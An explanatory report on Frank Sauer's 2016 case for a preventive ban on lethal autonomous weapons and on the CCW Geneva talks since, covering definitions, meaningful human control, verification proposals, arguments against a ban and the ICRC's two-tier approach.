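# Frank Sauer's 2016 case for banning autonomous weapons, and the Geneva talks since

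## Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks up to October 2016

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, and opponents call them "killer robots". Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether to prohibit or restrict them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. By December 2026 they had not agreed on a treaty.

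Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, argued early on for a ban. He wrote *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), published in the October 2016 issue of *Arms Control Today*, to influence CCW members, who were due to decide that December whether to move the subject from informal meetings to a formal group of government experts, and with what instructions. Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small network of specialists in robotics, AI and arms control that was campaigning for a ban. He had addressed the diplomats on its behalf in the *ICRAC closing statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting* (2014).

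### Which weapons Sauer meant

Sauer started from the definition in the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (November 2012), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version was not radically different.

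Sauer slightly misquotes the Pentagon's definition, writing "seek, select and engage" and dropping the word "further". Adding "seek" suggests a weapon that goes looking for targets, but the Pentagon's definition is broader. It expressly includes "human-supervised" systems, which fire by themselves unless an operator overrides them. One example is a ship's gun that shoots down missiles without waiting for an order.

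The Pentagon let its forces use supervised systems of this kind for local defence of crewed bases and vehicles, as long as the systems did not select people as targets. It also allowed autonomous electronic attack on equipment, and "semi-autonomous" weapons that engage only targets a human has selected. The directive banned nothing outright, but three senior officials had to approve anything outside these categories before formal development and again before fielding.

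Sauer instead distinguished between automatic and autonomous weapons. He counted the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships and Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as automatic. Such weapons react to incoming missiles or mortar shells when a human would be too slow. They are stationary or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at objects, and repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits of time and setting. An autonomous weapon would move through open, unstructured surroundings for an extended period without human control or supervision. It would attack a variety of targets and might learn while operating.

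He admitted that the contrast is artificial, because autonomy is a continuum. He also accepted that automatic systems that target people at borders or fire back at the source of incoming shells already raised questions for the debate. The difficulty goes somewhat deeper than he allowed, because his contrast combines mobility, type of target, setting and duration, and a weapon can fit the automatic side on some of these and the autonomous side on others. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to CCW delegates from the British campaign group Article 36, describes a good example, the sensor-fuzed artillery shell. A commander launches the shell over a chosen area, where its sensors search for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. The group warned that a tractor or a school bus might also match. This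 weapon looks autonomous in Sauer's sense because it flies to its target and can kill a crew, but it looks automatic because it searches a limited area for a short time.

Sauer suggested that states could exempt defensive systems from any rules if their sole purpose was to protect human life by targeting only incoming munitions. That test depends on what the weapon shoots at, so nobody would have to settle how autonomous it is.

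The definition also determined whether a ban could still be *preventive*, meaning agreed before a weapon is in use. Sauer wrote that only precursors and technology demonstrators existed, including the experimental American X-47B, British Taranis and French-led nEUROn aircraft. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recorded that sixteen states, including the United States, Russia and Israel, also affirmed at a Geneva meeting in April 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. This claim holds only for something like Sauer's narrower class. It would have been hard to maintain under the Pentagon's definition, which covered supervised defences that forces already had.

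### How the CCW makes law

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) is a framework whose bans and restrictions are in separate agreements called protocols. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the others, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols in force, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. In 2016 the CCW had 123 member states.

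Any member may propose a new protocol. If a majority of members agrees, and at least eighteen do, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference, which "may agree" on a text. The article on new protocols does not set how many states must agree, and the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refer back to it. In practice members decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision, as Human Rights Watch (2021) complained after a later conference. Since consensus is more a habit than a written voting rule, members could in principle drop it. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, urges them to do so.

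Sauer relied on three precedents. The encouraging one is Protocol IV of 1995, which prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before anyone had used them. The United States and others opposed it at first. According to Human Rights Watch, they changed their position because governments recognised that their own forces would be better off if nobody had such lasers than if everybody did. Sauer thought the comparison "carries only so far". Autonomy promises armies much more than blinding lasers did, and universities and companies were working on the same robotics for civilian reasons. Protocol IV also prohibits only use and transfer, whereas the campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to prohibit development and production as well, which are harder to observe from outside.

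Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, by contrast, outside the CCW. In 1996 CCW members adopted a revised mines protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them. Canada then led willing governments in separate talks, and together with non-governmental organisations they concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. After a CCW conference in 2006 failed to deal with cluster munitions, Norway started another separate process, which led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. CCW members went on discussing cluster munitions until 2011, when their talks ended without a result.

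The CCW had produced one preventive ban, and its failures on two other weapons had pushed states into making stronger treaties elsewhere. Its main attraction is its membership, which includes all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Its drafters had stressed in the preamble that they wanted "the militarily significant States" to join. A group of states that negotiates outside the CCW can write a stricter treaty, but the states most able to build the weapon may not sign it.

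### From a campaign to a formal proposal, 2013 to 2016

In April 2013 non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, to press for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, called on governments to adopt national moratoria. That November members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus to take up the question, which the campaign's *Third UN meeting opens April 11* called "a rare feat in today's traditional disarmament diplomacy".

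Informal meetings of experts followed in Geneva in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance grew from 87 states to 90 and then 94, which was unusually high for meetings that could not make decisions. Sauer described the forum as a place "where good ideas go to die a slow death", but he took the turnout as a sign of exceptional momentum.

AI researchers joined the debate between the second and third meetings. An open letter published on 28 July 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its signatories warned that if any major military power pressed ahead, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". More than 1,000 specialists had signed at publication. By the following spring, over 3,000 robotics and AI experts had signed, as well as public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk,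 according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Arms Debate Set for Next Step* (2016). Because the proposed ban covered only "offensive" weapons, it left room for defences like Phalanx, much as Sauer's exemption would.

Sauer counted 14 states in favour of a preventive ban, the same number as the campaign. Wareham named them as Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, the State of Palestine and Zimbabwe. Sauer also wrote of a growing number of "states-parties" calling for a ban, but three of the 14 were not parties to the CCW. The attendance list in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) shows that Egypt had signed without ratifying, and that Ghana and Zimbabwe had not joined. At most 11 of the CCW's 123 members had therefore asked for a ban. In 2013 Article 36 had listed China,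 Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as possibly developing more autonomy in combat, and none of them was among the 14.

On the other side, Sauer reported, only Israel and the United States had argued that autonomous weapons might bring benefits, and no country had vigorously defended building them. American diplomats spoke of greater precision and fewer civilian casualties, and Israeli diplomats of military and humanitarian advantages. This was accurate, but it is weak evidence that the remaining states were open to a ban, because a government could decline to praise the weapons in public and still refuse to give them up. According to Wareham, China, and to a lesser extent Russia, spent much of the April 2016 meeting responding to others without disclosing a position of their own. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey held that existing international humanitarian law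 was enough. That law governs armed conflict and, among other things, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

### Meaningful human control

The nearest thing to common ground was the phrase "meaningful human control". Sauer dated it to the end of 2013, when Article 36 put it to CCW delegates in its November memo, but the group had already used it that April in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. A British minister had promised that weapons would "always be under human control", while a Ministry of Defence doctrine paper described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" that could be legal. Article 36 replied that a promise of human control means little by itself, because some human always sets the parameters of a mission, and that what mattered was how much control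 people had over each individual attack.

It set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, and the likely effects of the weapon. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, would fail the first requirement. In its November memo the group added that commanders already control weapons such as the sensor-fuzed shell by limiting what counts as a target, how large an area the weapon searches and for how long. A commander can know what else is in a small area during a short search and judge the risk to civilians, but that judgement becomes less reliable as the area and search time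 increase.

The Pentagon's standard was looser than Article 36's. Its 2012 directive required designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. Sauer objected that someone might decide that in certain circumstances the appropriate level is none. The requirement was also about design, and a commander could satisfy it by using good judgment when sending the weapon out, whereas Article 36 wanted human control over every attack the weapon then made.

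How much that difference matters depends on whether human control while a weapon is being developed and deployed can make up for little or no control when it selects and attacks a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross raised this question at the April 2016 meeting, in a statement printed alongside Sauer's article. If it can, the American standard may be adequate; otherwise, most of what Sauer called autonomous weapons would be unacceptable however carefully engineers designed them.

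Many governments took up the phrase without answering that question. As the phrase spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers were leaving out "over individual attacks", so one might mean control over a weapon system in general and another might mean control over its critical functions. Sauer nevertheless treated keeping weapons under meaningful human control and banning autonomous weapons as "two sides of the same coin". In April 2016 the Dutch government, by contrast, opposed deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control but declined, in the same statement, to support even a moratorium.

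The April meeting ended with a compromise phrase, "appropriate human involvement", which the meeting's German chair, Michael Biontino, presented as bringing the two formulas closer together. Delegates also agreed to propose that states "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts at the December conference. The group, a formal body open to all members, would draw up a working definition and look for "possible recommendations on options". Wareham called this unambitious and warned against a long process with a weak result. Sauer wanted the conference to give the group a strong mandate to prepare new law.

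## What Sauer argued in October 2016

Sauer began with the military advantages of autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a radio link to its operator. An enemy can jam or hijack the link, the signal can give away the aircraft's position, and every command arrives with some delay. A weapon that picks its own targets needs no link, so it can keep fighting under jamming and react sooner than a remotely controlled opponent. The delay probably matters most. Sauer and the physicist Jürgen Altmann noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that chains of short-range relays can already carry commands without necessarily revealing a weapon's location, but relays do not remove the delay.

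The other benefit was humanitarian. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. It feels no anger or panic, and designers can give it better sensors than human eyes. It might also avoid the human tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

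Most of Arkin's evidence was about people. He cited a 2006 US military survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. A machine could improve on that without being perfect, but the survey is no evidence that anyone could build such a machine. Arkin admitted that it was too early to tell, and he listed distinguishing combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. His airliner example is also ambiguous, because the physicist Mark Gubrud partly blamed the same disaster on too much reliance on automated systems under time pressure, in his IEEE Spectrum essay *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*

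### Objections that better machines might answer

Sauer warned that autonomous weapons might attack their own side faster than anyone could stop them. He cited *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) by Paul Scharre, who had helped to write the Pentagon's 2012 directive. Scharre measured the danger by how much harm a faulty weapon can do before a person corrects it. He compared two anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has already chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a flying munition, can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for any radar in a wide area. A drone with several missiles could repeat a mistake until it had fired them all. Because identical weapons share their faults, many could also make the same mistake at once, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers.

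During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements. People were involved in both decisions and failed to prevent the shootdowns, but they then regained control and kept the errors from spreading. Scharre concluded that armies should combine human and machine judgement wherever possible.

This is a good reason for armies to keep people in control, but a fairly weak argument for a treaty, because an army that fears for its own troops has a motive to hold back even without a treaty. But competition might weaken that motive. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, but that it might face a rival more willing to do so and would then have to decide how to compete.

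Sauer's legal objection also depends on the state of technology. Telling civilians from combatants can require judging a person's intentions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous robots could not do this, since a machine may not recognise that a civilian is frightened rather than hostile. There is also no accepted formula for weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Sauer, citing the roboticist Sharkey (2012), doubted that software could reproduce these judgements in the foreseeable future. If it could not, the more humane warfare that Arkin envisaged would not come about either.

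That doubt is much more persuasive for a city street than for the open sea. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman pointed out that designers can avoid the hardest judgements, and suggested programming a weapon to hold fire whenever it detects a person within a set distance, or using it only where there are few civilians. The legal difficulty therefore supports limits on where autonomous weapons operate more than it supports a total ban.

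### Objections that would remain

Improving each side's weapons would not make it possible to predict how they would react to each other. *Speed Kills*, a blog post by Altmann and Sauer (2016) published before the April meeting in Geneva, describes two hostile swarms of drones close together during a crisis. Either swarm could destroy the other within seconds, so each side's software must fire almost immediately or risk losing its weapons. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires in response, and the other fires back. Neither government can test how the two swarms would interact beforehand, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

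Sauer compared this to the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Automated trading at least worsened the fall, though Scharre noted that its cause remained in dispute. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices drop too fast, but in war nobody has the authority to stop both sides.

An earlier false alarm shows how a person can catch a computer's error. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Swarms might leave a person only seconds to make such a judgment, whereas Petrov had minutes.

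The market crash shows that competing programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but not how often rival weapons would do so. A government could also program its weapons to wait when a warning is ambiguous, at the risk of losing them if the attack is real. Sauer claimed only that accidental war was possible, which seems right.

Sauer also worried about deliberate attacks. Small, stealthy or low-flying weapons are hard to detect, especially when they send no radio signals. Altmann and Sauer described how swarms could attack nuclear delivery systems, antennas and air intakes, and how underwater vehicles could track submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Even if such an attack is unlikely to succeed, a government that fears its nuclear forces might not survive a first strike has a reason to use them early in a crisis.

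Better technology makes this problem worse because it makes the weapons harder to find. But much of the danger comes from the weapons being small, cheap and unmanned, and a remotely controlled swarm would be too. Altmann and Sauer acknowledged that in the 1990s precision weapons had begun to blur the line between conventional and nuclear threats. A ban on autonomy would reduce the risk of a disarming attack but not remove it.

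The accountability gap is more a legal problem than an engineering one, because nobody can court-martial a machine. Sauer added that modern targeting passes through many specialists and levels of command, so a machine that took over the whole process would also be making political decisions. Anderson and Waxman replied that states remain responsible for how they fight, and that courts could still punish people for grossly improper design or deployment. Such punishment covers recklessness, but not cases in which everyone took care and the weapon still killed civilians unlawfully. Anderson and Waxman were willing to accept some loss of individual liability if fewer people died overall.

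Sauer considered human dignity the more fundamental concern. An algorithm bears no moral responsibility, so letting it decide to kill someone is arguably wrong in itself, however accurate it is. He drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making* that people and states have a duty not to hand such decisions to machines. Anderson and Waxman disagreed, arguing that what matters morally is how reliably the attacker behaves, whether it is a person or a machine.

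No experiment could settle that disagreement. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded in *Robots and Respect* that the theoretical basis for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. But the dignity objection concerns machines that kill people, so it gives little reason to forbid one that attacks only unmanned equipment.

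### Why act before anyone had the weapons?

Sauer thought a ban would be easiest while nobody had autonomous weapons in his narrow sense. No government would have to scrap an arsenal, and all would avoid the cost and danger of an arms race. He thought waiting was risky because the parts were already spreading. Altmann and Sauer reported that the price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and converting such a drone to fire at a simple pattern was already feasible. Software is also easy to copy and steal. Once one leading state fielded autonomous weapons, others would probably follow, and extremist groups might obtain them too.

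The claim that nobody had fully autonomous weapons was already doubtful, since Scharre classed the Harpy as one, though it attacks only radars as it roams widely. Anderson (2017) also questioned the urgency, asking why states wanted a treaty on largely hypothetical weapons when they showed little interest in one on cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading quickly. One answer, on Sauer's reasoning, is that governments find it harder to give up a weapon after they have invested in it. But he also wanted to act early because the weapons are easy to copy, and that makes it easier to cheat on a ban.

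The table below is this report's own illustration of the problem, and its numbers are not estimates. Two rival states each choose whether to build autonomous weapons. Higher numbers are better, and State A's payoff comes first.

| | State B refrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3, to an arms race, worth 1. Yet each does better by building whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. Now suppose that both have accepted a ban, and that if B catches A cheating, B builds the weapons too and A ends up with 1. If *p* is the probability of detection, A can expect

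4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

from cheating. Restraint pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*p*, so *p* must be at least one third.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If undetected cheating were worth 7, the probability of detection would have to be at least two thirds. If B discovered the cheating late, so that A kept some of its lead and got 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be one half. If an arms race were as dangerous as Sauer feared and was worth 0, the threshold would be only one quarter. Sauer called a *verifiable* ban the optimal solution, and his argument depends on the ban being verifiable.

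### Checking for a software switch

Sauer admitted that verification would be difficult, because full autonomy might come down to "merely flipping a software switch". A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical. Altmann and Sauer added that no state would let inspectors examine its weapons' software, and that even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes.

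In reply Sauer pointed to a proposal by Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for ICRAC. They wanted states to prove after an attack that a person had ordered it, since nobody could prove that a weapon was incapable of acting alone. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
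2. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to scrutiny, stores the time and a *hash* of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit.
3. The box sends the hash and time to a second box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, which disclose nothing about the attack itself.
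5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the full record and checks it against the hash.

States would also register remotely operated weapons, pass national laws against autonomous ones and declare any they already had. Gubrud and Altmann, like Sauer, would exempt human-supervised defences against incoming munitions.

The scheme could expose a state that altered a record or could not produce one. It is much less useful against a state that installs an autonomous mode and leaves it off until a war begins. Gubrud and Altmann conceded a significant risk that states would hide such modes, but thought that the testing a powerful autonomous weapon requires would be hard to conceal. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) was confident that the records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would deter cheating.

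That confidence seems premature. The one-third threshold depends on discovering a violation early enough to respond, but glass boxes record attacks that have already happened. Gubrud and Altmann also considered their measures sufficient only for weapons aimed at people and nonstrategic military targets. Strategic threats might need stronger measures, which they left for later, but the threat to nuclear forces was one of Sauer's main reasons for wanting a ban.

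They also noted that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, including the one on blinding lasers, but a state that cheated on that ban would gain little.

### The case against a ban

Anderson and Waxman agreed that states should settle how to judge these weapons before designs became fixed, but they thought a ban treaty was the wrong way to do it. They considered existing law an adequate basis. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group Article 36 is named, already obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States and its partners to develop standards through such reviews, explain them publicly and persuade others to adopt them.

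Their main practical objection was that autonomy would arrive in small steps. An armed scout robot might at first point out threats and wait for a soldier's approval. A later version might attack unless the soldier vetoed it, and the next might ask permission only when it expected too many civilian casualties. Negotiators would struggle to agree on which step made the robot illegal.

They also expected a ban to have little influence on the states most likely to build the weapons. An unlawful autonomous weapon is easier to make than a lawful one, so countries that observed the ban could face cruder and more dangerous machines. Anderson, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expected even a moratorium to attract mainly the states with the least invested. The 14 governments that supported a ban in 2016 fit that prediction fairly well. A treaty that also prohibited development would prevent anyone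 from testing Arkin's claim.

Sauer's best answer on existing law is that government lawyers can approve two weapons that are each lawful alone but start a war when they meet. Anderson and Waxman acknowledged the danger of unpredicted interactions, but national reviews are poorly suited to assessing it because the reviewers cannot see the other side's software. Altmann and Sauer added that only a few states conduct such reviews and none has to share the results.

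Sauer can respond to the problem of small steps by using meaningful human control to draw the line according to what the person does. The scout robot would cross that line when the soldier no longer had enough time and information to make a real decision. Negotiators would still have to agree on how much is enough, which he called the key challenge in Geneva.

Sauer had much less to offer on states that refuse to join. He appealed to political will without explaining why a government that expects to win the arms race would have any. Supporters and opponents of a ban also disagree about what each outcome would be worth. If careful armies could use autonomous weapons to spare civilians, as Anderson and Waxman hoped, two rival states might be better off if both had them than if neither did, and a ban would then benefit neither state. Sauer's argument therefore holds only if the risks of escalation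 and surprise attack outweigh those possible gains. He made a plausible case that they do, but he could not measure the risks or the gains.

### Four outcomes and what Sauer recommended

Sauer foresaw four ways in which the Geneva process might end:

- CCW members could agree by consensus on a legally binding preventive ban that included the major powers.
- They could accept restrictions short of a ban, for example by allowing autonomous weapons to attack only equipment.
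- They could adopt a non-binding code of best practice, probably built around existing law and weapons reviews.
- They could achieve nothing tangible, perhaps while a leading state fielded the weapons and set off an arms race.

Without giving probabilities, Sauer wrote that the diplomatic mood made a ban seem possible, but he warned that an autonomy arms race might already have begun. The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the British Brimstone missile could choose targets by themselves in the last phase of flight.

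A year later Altmann and Sauer considered a narrower bargain in which the leading powers would agree to keep their swarms apart or not to target nuclear weapons. They thought it unlikely because states would lose too much military capability. This reasoning is awkward for supporters of a ban, because a ban would take even more capability from the same states. Altmann and Sauer hoped its larger benefits would make up for that loss. Unlike the bargain, a ban would also answer the ethical objection.

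Sauer called for a strong mandate for the Group of Governmental Experts, preferably to prepare a ban. He also urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons at home, and singled out European Union members because most countries developing the technology had no policy on it. If the CCW failed, he wanted like-minded governments to work with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and pursue a ban by other means.

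He expected the last route to begin with stigma. People already felt a taboo against machines deciding to kill, and such informal norms have led to treaties before. A treaty could address the objections based on dignity and civilian protection reasonably well, because each state that joins changes how its own forces behave. It would protect less against accidental escalation, since two rivals outside the treaty could still deploy their swarms against each other.

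## Expert talks and Sauer's later writing, December 2016 to 2023

CCW members created the expert group Sauer had asked for, but did not give it the strong mandate he wanted. On 16 December 2016 their Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". According to the United Nations record, the group was to meet for ten days in 2017, follow "the agreed recommendations" from April 2016 and submit a report. So it could work on a definition and look for options, but it had no instruction to negotiate new law or even to prepare a negotiation. Members had given a similar group a stronger mandate in 2002, when they told it to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, and they adopted Protocol V a year later.

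Even governments that wanted the group had asked for little. The Council of the EU had hoped only that the conference would endorse the April recommendations. Reaching Critical Will complained in *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons*, a report for campaigners, that members "took the most minimal steps possible" on every issue before them.

The group then lost half of its first year because some members had not paid their dues. It met only once, from 13 to 17 November 2017, with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill in the chair. By then 22 states wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons. France and Germany instead proposed a political declaration, a non-binding public promise that humans would keep making the final decisions about lethal force. The United States thought it too early to aim at any particular outcome, and Russia saw no need for new rules. Nobody had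 disputed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and the experts agreed that it does.

### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

The GGE agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and CCW members adopted the full list that November. The principles are political commitments, so a state does not break the law merely by ignoring one, though several repeat duties that states already have. Under them, states accept that:

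- humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful;
- humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and act within a chain of command;
- developers should assess risks and guard against hacking, theft and terrorist acquisition;
- policy should not treat the machines as if they were human, or hold back peaceful technology;
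- the CCW is a suitable forum, and its members should balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

The eleventh principle allows people and machines to interact in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as the weapon's use complies with the law. It does not settle the main disagreement of 2016, which was whether a person must control each attack. No principle prohibits any weapon or sets a minimum level of human control. According to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the German government nevertheless called the list a "politically binding regulation". He counted five of the eleven principles as legal in nature and found that none referred to ethics.

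Members also told the GGE to spend 2020 and 2021 on "aspects of the normative and operational framework". They had never before asked it for a specific product, though the phrase could describe a treaty or a manual of good practice. About thirty countries, 26 of them CCW members, wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. In the spring of 2016, at most 11 members had asked for a ban.

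The states that resisted had different reasons. Russia argued in a 2019 paper that "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms" would address any concerns. The United States wanted to keep exploring how weapons that select and attack targets themselves could comply with humanitarian law, and perhaps improve compliance. According to Sauer, India saw the weapons as a chance to catch up with more advanced militaries. Negotiators might satisfy the United States with a text that permits careful uses of autonomy. India would be harder to satisfy, because any effective limit would remove some of the advantage it hoped to gain.

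### From banning a weapon to requiring control

Sauer changed his argument during these years, partly in two papers with Elvira Rosert, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) still supported a ban but said campaigners were defending it badly. Their most prominent argument was that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. That argument would fail if engineers solved the problem, which Rosert and Sauer considered unlikely but possible. It also seemed to imply that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares civilians.

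They wanted campaigners to put human dignity first. They argued that a machine has no idea what it means to take a life, so it reduces its victim, soldier or civilian, to a data point. They answered the objection that the victim is dead either way by saying that a society whose soldiers no longer bear the burden of killing risks losing touch with humanitarian norms. Sauer had already called dignity the more fundamental concern in 2016, but he had given it much less prominence.

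This makes the case more durable, because it would still hold if sensors improved, but narrower, because it does not cover attacks on unmanned equipment or accidental war. Rosert and Sauer also relied on opinion polls, including one in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. Such polls suggest the argument would win public support, but do not show that it is correct.

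A year later, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) questioned the ban itself. They compared the campaign with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines. Blinding lasers destroy eyesight and mines tear off limbs, so campaigners could show people the injury and diplomats could name the weapon that caused it. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. Almost any weapon can be given autonomy, and the same weapon can be more autonomous on one day than on another. They concluded that autonomy is a function and not a category of weapon, and that states should therefore add to humanitarian law a positive duty to keep meaningful human control.

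In 2016 Sauer had wanted like-minded governments to leave the CCW if it failed. He and Rosert now thought it was too early for that, because the supporters were mainly countries of the global South, Austria was the only EU member among them, and no government had taken the lead as Canada and Norway had done before. They preferred to challenge the consensus rule and seek a majority vote inside the CCW. The history they recount gives some support for leaving, though. Only 25 states backed the declaration on cluster munitions in 2006, and the process outside the CCW still produced a treaty. But that group included several European middle powers, which the supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons lacked.

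In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer used the word "regulation" instead of "ban" and explained why. He still described a ban and human control as two sides of the same coin, but added that they are different ways of approaching the issue. He also abandoned his distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons, and cited his 2016 article as an example of that distinction. He wrote that engineers recognise no clear boundary between the two, and that what matters is which targets a weapon attacks.

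He divided an attack into steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it and engaging it. An autonomous weapon completes all of them without a person. Phalanx and Patriot air defences therefore count as autonomous when they fire by themselves. How much human control a weapon needs depends on the situation. A frigate at sea can fire automatically at incoming missiles for a short time and still be under human control through its design and the way its crew uses it. A tank in a city needs a person with a good understanding of the scene to trigger every shell.

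This solves the definition problem in the 2016 article, since nobody has to decide whether a weapon is autonomous. But negotiators still have the equally hard job of setting the right level of control for each situation. Sauer suggested that they first agree on the general duty, then study particular weapons and scenarios together, and then draw up standards that vary with the weapon, its targets, its surroundings and the length of its mission.

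Sauer continued to warn about escalation, with some new evidence. In a war game run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, players set their forces to full autonomy to signal resolve, and in one case the machines escalated a situation in which nobody had meant to use force. The game shows how such an accident could happen, but one game is not enough to estimate how likely it is. Sauer also gave armies a more self-interested reason for restraint. Removing a weapon's radio link eliminates one weakness but creates others, because an enemy can feed the weapon false GPS signals or alter objects so that its vision software misidentifies them.

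Sauer no longer explained how to verify compliance with the rules, although his 2016 case had depended on verification. He had also become more pessimistic. He expected the CCW to produce at most a declaration or a catalogue of best practices, and thought the talks might collapse.

### The two-tier approach

Governments were meanwhile moving away from a total ban in a different way, through a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The approach spares states from outlawing missile defences they already rely on, and it can attract governments that accept some limits but would never give up autonomy entirely.

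The International Committee of the Red Cross backed this approach in May 2021. Its starting point was that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will strike, when or where. The ICRC (2021) recommended two prohibitions:

- states should rule out unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
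- they should rule out autonomous weapons that target people.

Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. States would restrict them to certain targets, such as objects that are military by nature, and limit how long, over what area and on what scale they operate. States would use these weapons only where there are no civilians, and would make sure that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time.

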